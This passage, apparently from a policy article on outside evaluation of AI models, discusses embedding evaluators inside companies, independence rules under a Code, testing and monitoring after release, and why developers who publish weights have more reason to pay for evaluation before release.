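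Another response is to place evaluators inside the company, where they could follow a model through training, read internal results and fine-tune copies without anyone sending the weights elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries that would suit this arrangement, including background checks, escorts, on-site document rooms and accounts that expire automatically. Evaluators would have more time and information, but Chan's problem could get worse, since someone who works in a company's offices every day depends even more on its goodwill. Under the Code, an evaluator is independent only if the company has no financial, operational or managerial control over them and they are free to reach their own conclusions. An evaluator inside the company would need a contract that guarantees this independence, and preferably the right to publish.

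Developers can also keep testing after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching research papers, public code, social media and rankings of AI agents for new techniques, and trying them on models already in use. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models and give enough independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

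Later testing can cover uses that didn't exist at release. OpenAI revised Astra's system card twice in September, first to add results from updated alignment tests and then to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. But repeated testing adds to the costs that evaluators already struggle with, and a new scaffold may mean retesting several models at once.

If a new test reveals a danger in a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can restrict or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has more reason to pay for long outside evaluations before release, and to include fine-tuning in them, because people who download the model can fine-tune it.
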